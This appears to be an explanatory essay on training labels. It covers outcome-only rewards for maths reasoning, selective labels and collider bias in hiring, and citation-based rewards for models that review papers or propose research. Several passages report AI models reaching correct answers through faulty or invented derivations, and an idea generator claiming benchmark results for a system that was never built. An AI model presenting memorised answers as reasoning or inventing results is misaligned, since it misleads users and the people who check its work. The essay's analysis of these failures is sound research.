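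Suppose a model works out half its answers step by step and gets 40% of those right. For the other half, it gives a half-remembered answer, presents it as a derivation, and is right 60% of the time. Training the model to imitate its correct answers raises the share of half-remembered answers from 50% to 60%. Its score rises from 50% to 52%, but the share of answers that are both correct and worked out step by step falls from 20% to 16%. On new problems, where it has nothing to remember, the model may do worse than before.

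*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for correct final answers. Four annotators then examined its correct solutions to competition problems and other maths questions, and sorted 131 faults into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases, which the researchers call "Miracle Steps", the correct result simply appeared after a confused or failed derivation.

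Memorisation probably explains some Miracle Steps. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. The problems were too hard and the possible answers too varied for blind guessing to succeed this often. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorisation is only a correlation.

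Stronger models of the time made similar mistakes. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly through bad reasoning, GPT-5 also reasoned badly in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The researchers picked these questions because they tend to produce such errors, so the rates overstate how often the models make them in general. Newer models may do better.

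They then changed the label to a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model learned to use the schemes to score solutions from 0 to 10. Training on these scores instead of final answers reduced Miracle Steps from 175 to 50. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and sound reasoning. The share of problems solved rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

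Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions, which could have biased the results in favour of the new method. Human checks found that it judged fairly accurately and didn't favour the retrained model. The share of problems solved also rose, from about 58% to 84%, when only the final answer counted, a measure that doesn't depend on Gemini's judgment. Some of that gain may come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from grading the reasoning. The researchers couldn't afford the experiment that would separate the two.

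False positives don't always take over. If the grader's mistakes are random, they work like the promotion lottery. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that it accepts a bad solution and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a good one. An approach that produces good solutions with probability q then earns a reward with probability

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × q

which still rises with q unless the two error rates add up to 1 or more. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn the pattern. In controlled arithmetic experiments, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that wrongly rejecting certain kinds of correct answer did about as much harm as random noise. Wrongly accepting certain kinds of bad answer sometimes made progress stall early and sometimes made performance collapse.

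But an experiment with realistic grading errors was more reassuring. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared two copies of a small programming model, one trained with a standard set of tests that lets some faulty code through and the other with stricter tests. Both improved, and the amount of faulty code that earned rewards stayed flat during training. The study used 250 tasks and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, so a more capable model might still exploit the gaps in the tests.

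The reasoning doesn't always matter to someone who only wants correct answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. During training, the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning in 19 of 40 puzzle-like tasks. On tasks where the answer ended up hardly depending on the reasoning, models trained to answer directly did about as well. The final answer may be a good label for a user with more puzzles of the same kind, but it is a worse one for a user who relies on the written steps to check the answer, or who hopes the method will carry over to harder problems. Yu and colleagues made the reasoning matter more, without losing accuracy, by adding a reward for it or by first training briefly on good examples.

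It is hard to tell from training alone whether a grader's mistakes are doing harm. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of answers and rewards doesn't help detect which accepted answers are wrong. No method that adjusts training using only this record can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without also losing correct ones. The paper's correction method uses an independent audit to mark a sample of the answers.

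## Learning only from those who were chosen

A program that marks maths answers can mark every one of them. An employer sees the work only of the people it hired, and the applicants it turned away leave no outcome at all. This is the problem of selective labels. Write S = 1 for an applicant the firm hired. A model trained on staff records then estimates

E[Y | x, S = 1]

but the firm will use it on applicants, for whom it needs E[Y | x]. The two are equal if, among people with the same features x, the firm's past choices had nothing to do with how well they would have done. They come apart if the recruiters knew something the model doesn't, such as how an interview went. And if the firm never hired anyone with features x, its records contain no evidence about such people, and the model has to guess from people who differ from them.

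### A test that looks half as good as it is

Suppose applicants to a firm take a test and have an interview. Each result is good half the time, and the two are independent. Job performance equals the number of good results, and the firm hires everyone with at least one.

| Test | Interview | Performance | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 2 | Yes |
| Good | Bad | 1 | Yes |
| Bad | Good | 1 | Yes |
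| Bad | Bad | 0 | No |

Among all applicants, those with a good test would average 1.5 points and those with a bad test 0.5, so a good test is worth 1 point. Staff with a good test also average 1.5. But staff with a bad test average 1, because the firm hired them only if they interviewed well. From its staff records alone, the firm would estimate that a good test is worth 0.5 points.

This is collider bias, a false association between two traits that appears among cases selected partly on both. Test and interview results are unrelated among applicants, but among staff they correlate at −0.5. The name comes from causal diagrams, in which the arrows from two causes collide at a common effect. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024), a physics paper, gives the example of a college that admits students for either academic or athletic excellence. Its athletes will seem worse at their studies, even if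 the two talents are unrelated in the population. The same bias can hide a real correlation, and the paper credits the economist Arthur Pigou with describing such a case in 1911.

The damage depends on how much the other trait matters. If a good interview adds w points to performance instead of 1, the apparent value of a good test among staff is

(1 + w/2) − w = 1 − w/2

With w = 2, a useful test looks worthless. With w = 3, its apparent value is −0.5, and a model given only test results will rank applicants who failed the test above those who passed. Hiring more people by the same rule won't change this.

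A model that also had the interview results would do better. Among staff who interviewed well, those who also did well on the test outperform those who did badly by 1 point, whatever w is. So the problem comes from information that influenced the recruiters but wasn't recorded, and a firm can reduce it by keeping proper interview records.

Range restriction is a different problem, and it can arise even when recruiters used nothing but the test. If a firm hires only high scorers, its staff have similar scores, and differences in performance among them come mostly from other things. Let r be the correlation between test and performance among applicants, and u the standard deviation of test scores among staff divided by that among applicants. With a straight-line relationship and the same scatter around it at every score, the correlation among staff is

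ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Suppose r = 0.5, scores follow a bell curve, and the firm hires the top tenth. Then u is about 0.41 and the correlation among staff is only 0.23. An extra point on the test still predicts as much extra performance as before, so a model can learn the right rule from these records, though it needs more of them. But someone who sees the 0.23 might discard a good test. Psychologists can invert the formula to estimate r, but they shouldn't assume that every trait is restricted. *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, an article on the study of expertise, points out that experts may still differ substantially in some attributes.

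### Early stars and later champions

In December 2025, *Science* published a review that set off an argument about these problems. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who had reached the top internationally, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and renowned composers. They reported that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are nearly 90% different people.

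The figure for sport comes from more than 50,000 athletes. Of the juniors who competed internationally, 82% never did so as adults. Of the adults who competed internationally, 72% had not done so as juniors. Let p be the share of early stars who became adult stars (18%) and r the share of adult stars who had been early stars (28%). The researchers' measure of overlap is

p / (1 + p(1 − r)/r) ≈ 12%

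This is the number of people who were stars at both ages, divided by the number who were stars at either. (The paper reports 13%, presumably from unrounded figures.)

The measure can make groups look very different simply because they differ in size. In one comparison, the top 1% of children on ability tests and the top 5% of adult earners were "99% different people". The second group is five times the size of the first, so even if every one of those children had become a top earner, the overlap would have been only 20%, and the groups 80% different. If ability and pay were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 0.8%.

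A second finding drew more criticism. Among the adult elite, the very best had tended to do worse when young than the people just below them. The review found this pattern both when it compared 508 world-class athletes with 420 who reached only national class, and when it compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three peaked 48 rating points above those ranked fourth to tenth, but at 14 they had been 62 points below them. World-class adults had also made slower progress early on and practised more disciplines besides their own. These differences were mostly around half a standard deviation.

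Güllich and colleagues took this to mean that programmes looking for future world-class adults should not select the top young performers. They suggest looking instead for above-average children who practise their own discipline a good deal but also practise others.

Alex Dimakis, a computer scientist, objected that the small overlap is a matter of base rates. Over 99% of young athletes never reach an international junior championship, so even if very few of them succeed later, those few can outnumber the early stars who do. The paper itself makes this point, and reports that the odds of reaching international level as an adult were 49 times as high for juniors who had reached international level as for everyone else.

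All these findings fit together in an invented population of 100,000 young athletes.

| | World-class as adults | Next tier down | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stars | 20 | 160 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 380 | 98,540 | 99,000 |

Here 18% of early stars join the adult elite and make up 28% of it, and 88% of the people in the two groups combined belong to only one. Early stars are 20% of the world-class adults but 30% of the tier below, so within the elite, early success goes with a lower rank. Yet an early star has a 2% chance of becoming world-class, compared with 0.08% for anyone else, which makes early stars 25 times as likely to get there. A talent scout needs this last comparison, but can't make it from data on the adult elite alone.

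In a preprint written soon after the review appeared, Michel Nivard attributed the negative correlation to collider bias. In his simulations, early and adult performance were positively correlated in the whole population but negatively correlated in a sample where entry depended on both. *Selektions bias*, a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, quotes the preprint's conclusion that the negative slope is "the mechanical consequence of selection".

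That may be too strong. Güllich and colleagues chose their elite groups by adult results, and dropping weaker adults from a sample doesn't change the early records of those who remain. If early and adult performance follow bell curves and are positively correlated, selecting on adult results alone will weaken the correlation but won't reverse it. It reverses only if early performance affects who enters the sample in some other way, or if luck is distributed unequally, as it was among the volatile workers who displaced better ones at the top.

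Selection could make people with weak early records look unusually promising. Coaches may drop slow starters unless they see something special in them, so the slow starters who remain will be more promising than most. A scientist with a modest early record may need a bigger discovery to be nominated for a Nobel Prize. A commenter on The Common Reader, a newsletter, argued that the researchers should have started with elite adults and looked back at their youth. They did something close to this for athletes, but it doesn't remove the problem if early performance had already determined who was still competing.

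*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on research into expertise, uses simulations and records from chess and athletics to argue more broadly that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor's apparent effect. The result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researchers define the elite. Selection can also create false trade-offs. If athletes can reach the top either by practicing one sport intensely or by picking up skills in several, champions who did less of the first will tend to have done more of the second.

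The chess results suffer most from narrow definitions. The comparison of ratings at 14 includes only 24 players. The overlap figure covers 77 top-ten juniors and 26 top-ten adults, so a child ranked eleventh in the world doesn't count as an early star. The Growth Equation's *Making Sense of the New Study on Performance That Went Viral* criticizes this cutoff and quotes Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, who would be shocked if more than one or two top-ten players of the last 50 years had not been elite and dedicated from very early on. Kasparov and the review can both be right, because a child can be a formidable player at 13 without being among the ten best in the world.

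Güllich and colleagues argue that neither range restriction nor regression to the mean would explain a negative correlation among the elite, or predictors that point in opposite directions for juniors and adults. The argument has some force against range restriction, because range restriction normally shrinks a correlation without changing its sign. But it doesn't address collider bias, which can change the sign.

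Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents and coaches, sensibly accepts the finding that early and adult stars overlap less than people think but warns against concluding that early success or specialisation does harm. The negative correlation may well be accurate for these particular elites, but a coach can't use it to predict what would happen if a given child practised less.

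If careers resembled these sporting ones, early success, such as promotion within five years, would be strong evidence in a person's favour, but a firm that used it as its label and considered only those people for senior posts would miss about 72% of its best candidates. The firm would make a worse mistake if it trained a model to tell its outstanding executives from its merely good ones. In the invented population, such a model would learn to count early success against people, and the firm would then apply that rule to applicants for whom early success is a very good sign.

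### Choosing people in order to learn about them

One remedy for missing outcomes is to collect them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this in *Hiring as Exploration*, using past applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. They studied the decision of whom to invite to a first interview. Their label was whether an applicant, if interviewed, would get an offer and accept it.

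They compared two algorithms. The supervised-learning model estimates each applicant's chance of being hired and picks the highest. The exploring model starts from a similar estimate but adds a bonus for uncertainty. In its general form, its score is

estimated chance + c × uncertainty of the estimate

where c sets how much the firm is willing to gamble. Suppose the company has interviewed many people like Ana and few like Ben. A model might put Ana's chance at 30%, give or take 2 points, and Ben's at 25%, give or take 10. The supervised model picks Ana. With c = 1, the exploring model scores Ana at 32 and Ben at 35, and picks Ben. If interviews with people like Ben go badly, the estimate falls and the margin shrinks, so the model stops choosing them. If they go well, the company has found a group of good candidates that it used to overlook. Computer scientists call this the upper-confidence-bound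 method, and they developed it for "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which a player has to divide a limited number of pulls between machines that have paid well and machines hardly tried.

Both models kept updating their estimates, but the supervised one never chose applicants in order to learn from them. Because the study replayed old applications, each model could learn from an applicant it chose only if the company had interviewed that person.

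The researchers therefore faced the selective-labels problem in their own evaluation. The company had never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms selected, so nobody knew whether it would have hired them. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

The simplest method was to look only at people who were interviewed. Among them, applicants with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. The recruiters' own preferences, estimated from their past choices, were almost unrelated to who was hired, and if anything the relation was negative. But everyone in the sample had already passed the recruiters' screening, so range restriction would make their judgment look less useful than it was.

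The next method gives more weight to interviewed applicants of a kind the recruiters seldom chose. Suppose an algorithm picks 100 applicants with one kind of résumé and 100 with another. Recruiters interviewed 50 of the first group, of whom the company hired 20, and 10 of the second, of whom it hired 2. The plain average is 22 out of 60, or 37%. But each interviewed person in the first group stands for 2 applicants and each in the second for 10, so the weighted estimate is

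(20 × 2 + 2 × 10) / 200 = 30%

This works if, among applicants with similar résumés, recruiters' choice of whom to interview was unrelated to who would be hired. Li and colleagues think that is realistic here, because recruiters saw largely the same information as the algorithms and did not meet applicants before deciding. The estimate is less reliable for kinds of applicants whom recruiters almost never interviewed, because a few people then represent a great many. An exploring algorithm tends to select applicants of these kinds.

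The results by this method were as follows.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The figures are the same in the journal's 2025 manuscript and Li and colleagues' November 2024 draft. Both algorithms also chose more women than the recruiters did.

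### Strict and lenient screeners

The third method uses the company's random assignment of applications to screeners, and doesn't assume that recruiters picked at random among similar résumés. Some screeners granted interviews more readily than others, but because the assignment was random, strict and lenient screeners saw equally good applicants on average. If screeners could spot talent that the data didn't show, the applicants who got past a strict screener should have turned out better than those who got past a lenient one.

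Imagine that two screeners each read 1,000 applications. The strict one grants 50 interviews, which lead to 5 hires, and the lenient one grants 100, which lead to 10. The hiring rate among the lenient screener's extra interviewees is then

(10 − 5) / (100 − 50) = 10%

and the strict screener's choices did no better, at 5 out of 50. The extra strictness achieved nothing except fewer interviews. This calculation assumes that the lenient screener would have passed everyone the strict one passed, and that the choice of screener affects who is hired only through who gets an interview.

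Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Applicants selected by strict screeners had no better outcomes than those selected by lenient ones, which supports the assumption behind the weighted estimates. The method also identifies marginal applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to draw a lenient screener. Among them, those the exploring algorithm scored highly had better hiring outcomes and were more likely to be Black or Hispanic. Following the supervised model for these applicants would have raised the hiring rate by a similar amount but reduced the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees.

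The advantage over recruiters looks fairly solid, at least for this company and this label, because it shows up under methods with different weaknesses. The screener-based method applies only to borderline applicants, though, so it can't confirm the 32% and 27% figures, which cover everyone the algorithms would have chosen.

The more diverse choices don't seem to depend on favouring particular groups. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithms, Black, Hispanic and female applicants still made up a larger share of the algorithms' choices than of the recruiters'. The exploring model without that information chose more Asian and fewer White applicants than the version that had it. It also chose better candidates, judged by the hiring label, than a supervised model with quotas for each group.

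Exploration lowered the rate by roughly 5 points, from 32% to 27%. An employer with a single vacancy has little reason to accept that loss, since it won't be hiring again soon enough to use what it learns. A company that hires every year may make up the loss in later rounds, and it gets to consider people the supervised model would have kept ignoring.

### When the label itself is wrong

Getting hired is only a proxy for doing the job well, because it depends on what interviewers like and whether the applicant wants the job. Li and colleagues removed the applicant's decision by training models to predict offers instead of hires, and got similar results. But offers still reflect interviewers' preferences. If interviewers preferred people who shared their hobbies, a model could raise the hiring rate by finding more such people.

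For a small subset of those hired, the researchers also had performance ratings and later promotions. Both algorithms' scores seemed to correlate more positively with these outcomes than the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters. This is mildly reassuring, though the researchers call it only suggestive. These people had passed a recruiter's screening and an interview, so range restriction and collider bias could both distort the correlations. Ratings and promotions are also imperfect measures. The comparison provides no evidence that selecting for the hiring label made later performance worse, but it can't show how well the rejected applicants would have performed.

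Exploration can correct for missing outcomes. In the example of the test and the interview, the firm could hire a random tenth of the applicants with two bad results and count each of these recruits ten times. The value of a good test would then correctly be estimated at 1 point, whether a good interview is worth 1 point or 3. The drawback is that the firm would hire a few people who perform badly.

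Exploration can't repair a label that measures the wrong thing. At the firm described earlier, Northgate graduates were promoted more often because more of them had sponsors. If that firm had hired hardly anyone from Southgate, an exploring model would give Southgate applicants a bonus, and the firm would hire some and record who was promoted. With enough records, the estimated promotion rate would settle at 18% for Southgate, against 34% for Northgate, and the bonus would shrink. The firm would then go back to interviewing Northgate graduates, now with good promotion data to support the decision, although the two groups are equally good at the work. To find that out, the firm would have to give both groups sponsors at the same rate, or record something other than promotion.

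## Citations as the measure of good research

In science, the usual record of success is the citation, a mention of one paper in another's list of references. Citations are public and easy to collect, and in 2026 several teams used them to train language models that judge papers or propose new research. The aim is to identify or propose good research, meaning research that is sound, original and useful to others. Citation counts partly reflect these qualities, but people also cite a paper because its topic is fashionable, because they know the author, because they used its dataset, or because they think it is wrong.

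### A judge trained on 720,341 pairs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, first released in March and since revised, set out to teach a model "scientific taste", the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They define the potential impact of a paper p as the number of citations it can expect to receive over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

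Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t. This definition makes the label the target, so a model that predicted citations perfectly would count as having perfect judgment. Tong and colleagues appeal to David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations fit that view only loosely, because someone who cites a dataset because they used it hasn't compared it with rival papers and found it better.

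The researchers began with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same time, and kept a pair if the papers' citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 30 and 20 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 80 would not. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

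The judge is a language model that reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and picks the paper it predicts has more citations. In training, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one. The test pairs were further apart than the training pairs, and an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the results for a judge with 30 billion parameters.

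| Which paper has the higher… | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citation count (papers up to 2024) | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citation count (papers from 2025) | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citation count (biology preprints) | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review score | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention score | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model without such training, scored 81.6% on the first test. Memory of famous papers can't explain the judge's improvement, because the judge improved about as much on papers that appeared after its base model's release.

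The last two rows use online attention and review scores instead of citations. Online attention is another kind of popularity. The review scores, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, are a better check because reviewers read a submission before it has had much time to collect citations. But the test was easy, because Tong and colleagues used only the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of each year's submissions, with a typical gap of about 6 points on a 10-point scale, and did not match the pairs by topic. A judge could do well by spotting obviously weak abstracts.

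### From judging papers to proposing ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, which reads a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study. During training, the model writes eight ideas for each paper, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with the other seven, and each idea's reward is the share of these comparisons it wins.

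A panel of three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared the trained model's ideas with those of the same model before training. The trained model won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers were more recent than any in training. But the panel was told to pick the idea that would have the higher citation count, so the test repeats the label used in training. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues defend the panel by pointing out that it picked the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. However, those papers' abstracts described finished work, while an abstract for a study that nobody has done isn't constrained by actual results.

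A comparison in the same paper suggests that citations contributed less than the headline figure implies. The researchers trained another version with a judge that had not been trained on the citation data, and that version's ideas still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore came from optimising for a language model's existing predictions of what would be cited.

*HindSight* (2026) gives a reason to distrust such votes. It matched AI-generated ideas with papers that researchers published later, and found that ideas language models rated as more novel tended to have less impact. Ambitious, broadly worded ideas scored well but rarely matched any specific later paper. Some may have been good ideas that nobody pursued within the study's 30 months.

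In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) criticise Tong and colleagues' method because it compares papers with different aims, which lets a model rely on popular topics or on how results are phrased. They instead took about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and used a language model to reduce each to a research goal and an idea, leaving out the findings. They labelled each paper by its citations per year, using five bands that range from about 0.3 or fewer to 40 or more. Their reward model put 48.0% of test papers in the right band, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing.

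That reward model was then used to train an idea generator. The generator writes four ideas for each goal and learns from the differences in their scores. A popular goal raises all four scores equally, so it doesn't affect what the generator learns, but a fashionable method can still raise one idea's score above the others. The label also corrects only for a paper's age, not for its subfield.

Again only language models assessed the ideas, this time by comparing them with the idea in the original paper. By majority vote, 51.7% of the trained generator's ideas counted as impactful, up from 30.7% before training. The share rose with all three evaluators, but for the trained generator it ranged from 19.9% to 81.8% depending on the evaluator. One approved idea, for a system that detects faked faces, included the claim that the method achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets",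 although nobody had built the system. Earlier versions of the generator claimed no benchmark results for the same goal, so it may have learned to make such claims because training rewarded them.

### Reviews that rank later citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, apply the label to peer review. A model with 7 billion parameters first learned to write reviews and ratings from those of human reviewers at machine-learning conferences. A second round of training, on 5,567 accepted papers, rewarded it for giving each paper a rating close to

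min(10, c/5)

where c is the paper's citation count. Fifty citations are therefore enough for a 10. There is also a bonus for rating a paper 7 or higher if it has more than 150 citations. The formula makes no adjustment for field or year. A 2018 paper that collects 7 citations a year has 49 by 2025 and a target of 9.8, while a 2024 paper with 20 citations in its first year has a target of 4.

The researchers tested the system on 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another outlet later published. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with citations (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). The paper's headline figure of 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers, covers only the 1,000 most-cited of these papers, which no editor could have identified in advance.

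On the same 1,000 papers, ReviewGuard also outscored human reviewers on two other measures. It scored 0.729 to their 0.461 when the researchers ranked citations within each field and year, and 0.603 to 0.358 when they used the standing of the outlet that eventually published the paper. It is less impressive as a way to rescue good papers. Of the 211 papers that later received at least 29 citations, it rated 9.5% at 7 or higher, compared with 1.4% for human reviewers.

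In one small study, assessors rated the factual accuracy of reviews of 40 submissions without knowing which system had written each review. They gave ReviewGuard 3.84 and the version trained only on human reviews 3.92. Five of the 40 contained serious unsupported claims. The study did not test whether the ratings reflected how sound or original the papers were.

### What matching leaves in the label

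Matching on field and year, as Tong and colleagues do, removes two large distortions. Some fields cite far more than others, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Within a field and year, a simple model of what remains is

log c = q + t + a + v + b + ε

where q is quality, t the fashion for the topic, a the authors' standing, v the venue, b adoption as a benchmark, and ε luck. Suppose these are independent, all follow bell curves, and quality accounts for a quarter of the variance (an invented figure). Quality then correlates with log c at 0.5, and the more-cited of two papers is the better one with probability

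1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π = 2/3

Keeping only pairs with a large gap would raise this somewhat. A judge that agrees with citations on 83% of such pairs could agree with quality on anywhere from 50% to 84% of them. It would agree on 50% if all its mistakes fell on pairs where the better paper has more citations, and on 84% if they all fell on pairs where the worse paper does. We can't tell where in that range a judge lies from its accuracy on citations.

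Topic can affect citation counts even within a subfield such as computer vision, which contains both crowded and neglected problems. In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) looked for features inside two small language models that separate the most-cited quarter of computer science papers from the least-cited. Some of the most useful features picked up signs that a paper was a survey or the names of popular technologies, such as big data and cloud computing. A simple classifier using a handful of such features was right about two-thirds of the time. Its accuracy came partly from a paper's topic and type, neither of which measures quality.

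Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge had learned only to recognize broad topics and famous professors. They used 245 pairs of papers with very similar abstracts and 541 pairs that shared a computer science professor as an author. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in both sets, so the judge must have learned something else as well. The professor's co-authors could still differ, though, and one paper might have come from a well-funded company collaboration and the other from a student project.

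In ReviewGuard's data, a simple formula using only the authors' past citation records correlated with later citations at 0.42, not far below the human reviewers' 0.492, which suggests how much an author's standing can matter. Removing author names lowered ReviewGuard's own correlation only slightly, from 0.776 to 0.768, but a model can sometimes infer a prominent laboratory from the text.

Venue is harder to control for, and neither of Tong and colleagues' checks matches papers on it. A prestigious conference brings a paper more readers whatever its merits, but it also accepts better papers on average, so matching on venue would remove some real differences in quality along with the effect of prestige. Benchmarks raise a similar problem. One of the rejected papers that ReviewGuard rated highly is MMBench, a set of test questions for models that handle images and text. Human reviewers gave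 it 5.25 and ReviewGuard gave it 7.70, and it has since received 1,618 citations. Those citations are good evidence that MMBench is useful, but most people who cite a benchmark do so because they ran it, so they are weak evidence of careful design.

### Whether citations are the only signal available

Rasool and colleagues acknowledge an "inherent circularity" in training a system to predict citations and then evaluating it on citations, and they say that field, venue, authorship and benchmark adoption all confound the label. They defend citations as "the only ex post, objective signal at scale". They add that an editor may still find a citation forecast useful, that a better measure could replace citations in the reward, and that nobody should use the score to accept or reject papers.

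This defence is fair for an editor who wants to know which papers will attract attention, but weaker as a claim about what data exist. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had scientists rate hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and trained a model to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist would rate higher. In biology, the model was right 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability, which is more often than reviewers agree with one another. Ratings are opinions, not outcomes, so Rasool and colleagues could reply that they aren't "ex post". But the ratings separate novelty from feasibility, which a citation count mixes together.

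Citations may also become a worse label as more researchers write with AI. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) asked language models to choose which real papers to cite, with all signs of prestige hidden and a strict limit on the number of citations. Models from different companies favoured the same papers based on their titles and abstracts, and the study did not detect this preference in human experts given the same choices. If researchers let models choose their references, a future judge could improve its score by learning what other language models tend to cite.

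### Whether other measures agree with citations

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond a plain citation count by scoring 300 papers from six disciplines on seven dimensions. Citations make up 29.5% of the total score, the journal's prestige 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. The researchers set the weights by how well each dimension predicted citations and journal prestige in 998 quantum physics papers. Agreement with the total score therefore largely reflects agreement with citations.

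The separate dimensions are more informative. When ten language models scored the papers, their scores barely correlated with the benchmark's measures of novelty, conceptual innovation and disruptiveness (how far a paper breaks with earlier work). The models may be unable to recognise these qualities, or the measures may be poor, since the benchmark calculates them from things like the distance between texts and the number of topics. Gao and colleagues don't yet have expert ratings that could show which explanation is right.

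*SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) assembled 215,928 pairs that differ on one of seven measures. A small model trained on all seven picked the winner in 83.7% of pairs for awards, 72.0% for media attention, 69.9% for citations, 64.0% for mentions in patents, and about 63% for the popularity of code, datasets and AI models. Guessing would give 50%. The model averaged 68.5%, compared with 63.2% for models trained on one measure at a time. That suggests the measures have something in common, although the joint model also had several times as much training data. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether a model trained only on citations could predict the other six measures.

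The Nobel Prize pairs come closest to a test of quality, because each compares a prizewinning paper with another by the same scientist, so the author's standing is the same for both. The trained models picked the prizewinning paper in 89.8% of pairs. But these papers have been written about so widely that they were probably already in the models' training data.

In ReviewGuard's data, human reviewers' ratings of accepted papers had a correlation of only 0.18 with the papers' later citations. The correlation is low partly because every accepted paper had already satisfied its reviewers, which restricts the range of ratings. Even so, a label that correlates this weakly with expert readers' ratings needs other evidence that it measures quality.

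### Evidence that would tell quality from popularity

To test whether a judge has learned to recognize merit or just popularity, a team needs pairs of papers in which the better one has fewer citations. To find some, it could ask experts to read pairs of full papers on the same narrow topic, without names, venues or citation counts, and grade them for soundness and originality. The team would then show the judge only the pairs in which the experts preferred the less-cited paper. A judge that had learned popularity would mostly choose the more-cited one.

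Testing the same model before and after citation training would show what the training did. If its agreement with the experts on these pairs rose, the model would have learned about quality from a noisy label. If agreement fell while accuracy on citations rose, the model would have learned to favour popularity over quality. The test would need enough experts for their disagreements to average out, and some should come from outside the fashionable parts of the field.

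To test models that propose ideas, researchers would have to carry out the ideas. They could draw ideas at random from the trained and untrained versions of a model, do the research without knowing which version produced each idea, and have other experts grade the finished studies. Tong and colleagues leave carrying out some of the ideas to future work.

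## Testing the label against other evidence

Expert grades of research papers would be a second measure of the quality that citations are supposed to capture. An employer can also get a second measure, for example by having assessors grade work samples without knowing whose they are. If blind grades rank employees differently than promotions do, at least one of the two measures is wrong. These checks test only the label, so even if it is sound, a firm would need separate tests of what its trained model relies on.

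### Agreement with the right measures

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a measure should agree with measures of the same quality obtained by different methods (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). The methods have to differ because similar methods tend to share faults. Two supervisors may agree about an employee, for instance, because the same confident manner impressed them both. Campbell and Fiske treated agreement between similar methods as evidence of reliability, not validity.

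Their procedure measures at least two qualities by at least two methods and compares all the correlations. Suppose a firm wants to use managers' ratings of technical skill as its label. It also has the managers' ratings of teamwork, and it pays outside assessors to observe the same employees and rate both qualities.

| | Skill (manager) | Teamwork (manager) | Skill (assessor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teamwork (manager) | 0.60 | | |
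| Skill (assessor) | 0.30 | 0.25 | |
| Teamwork (assessor) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

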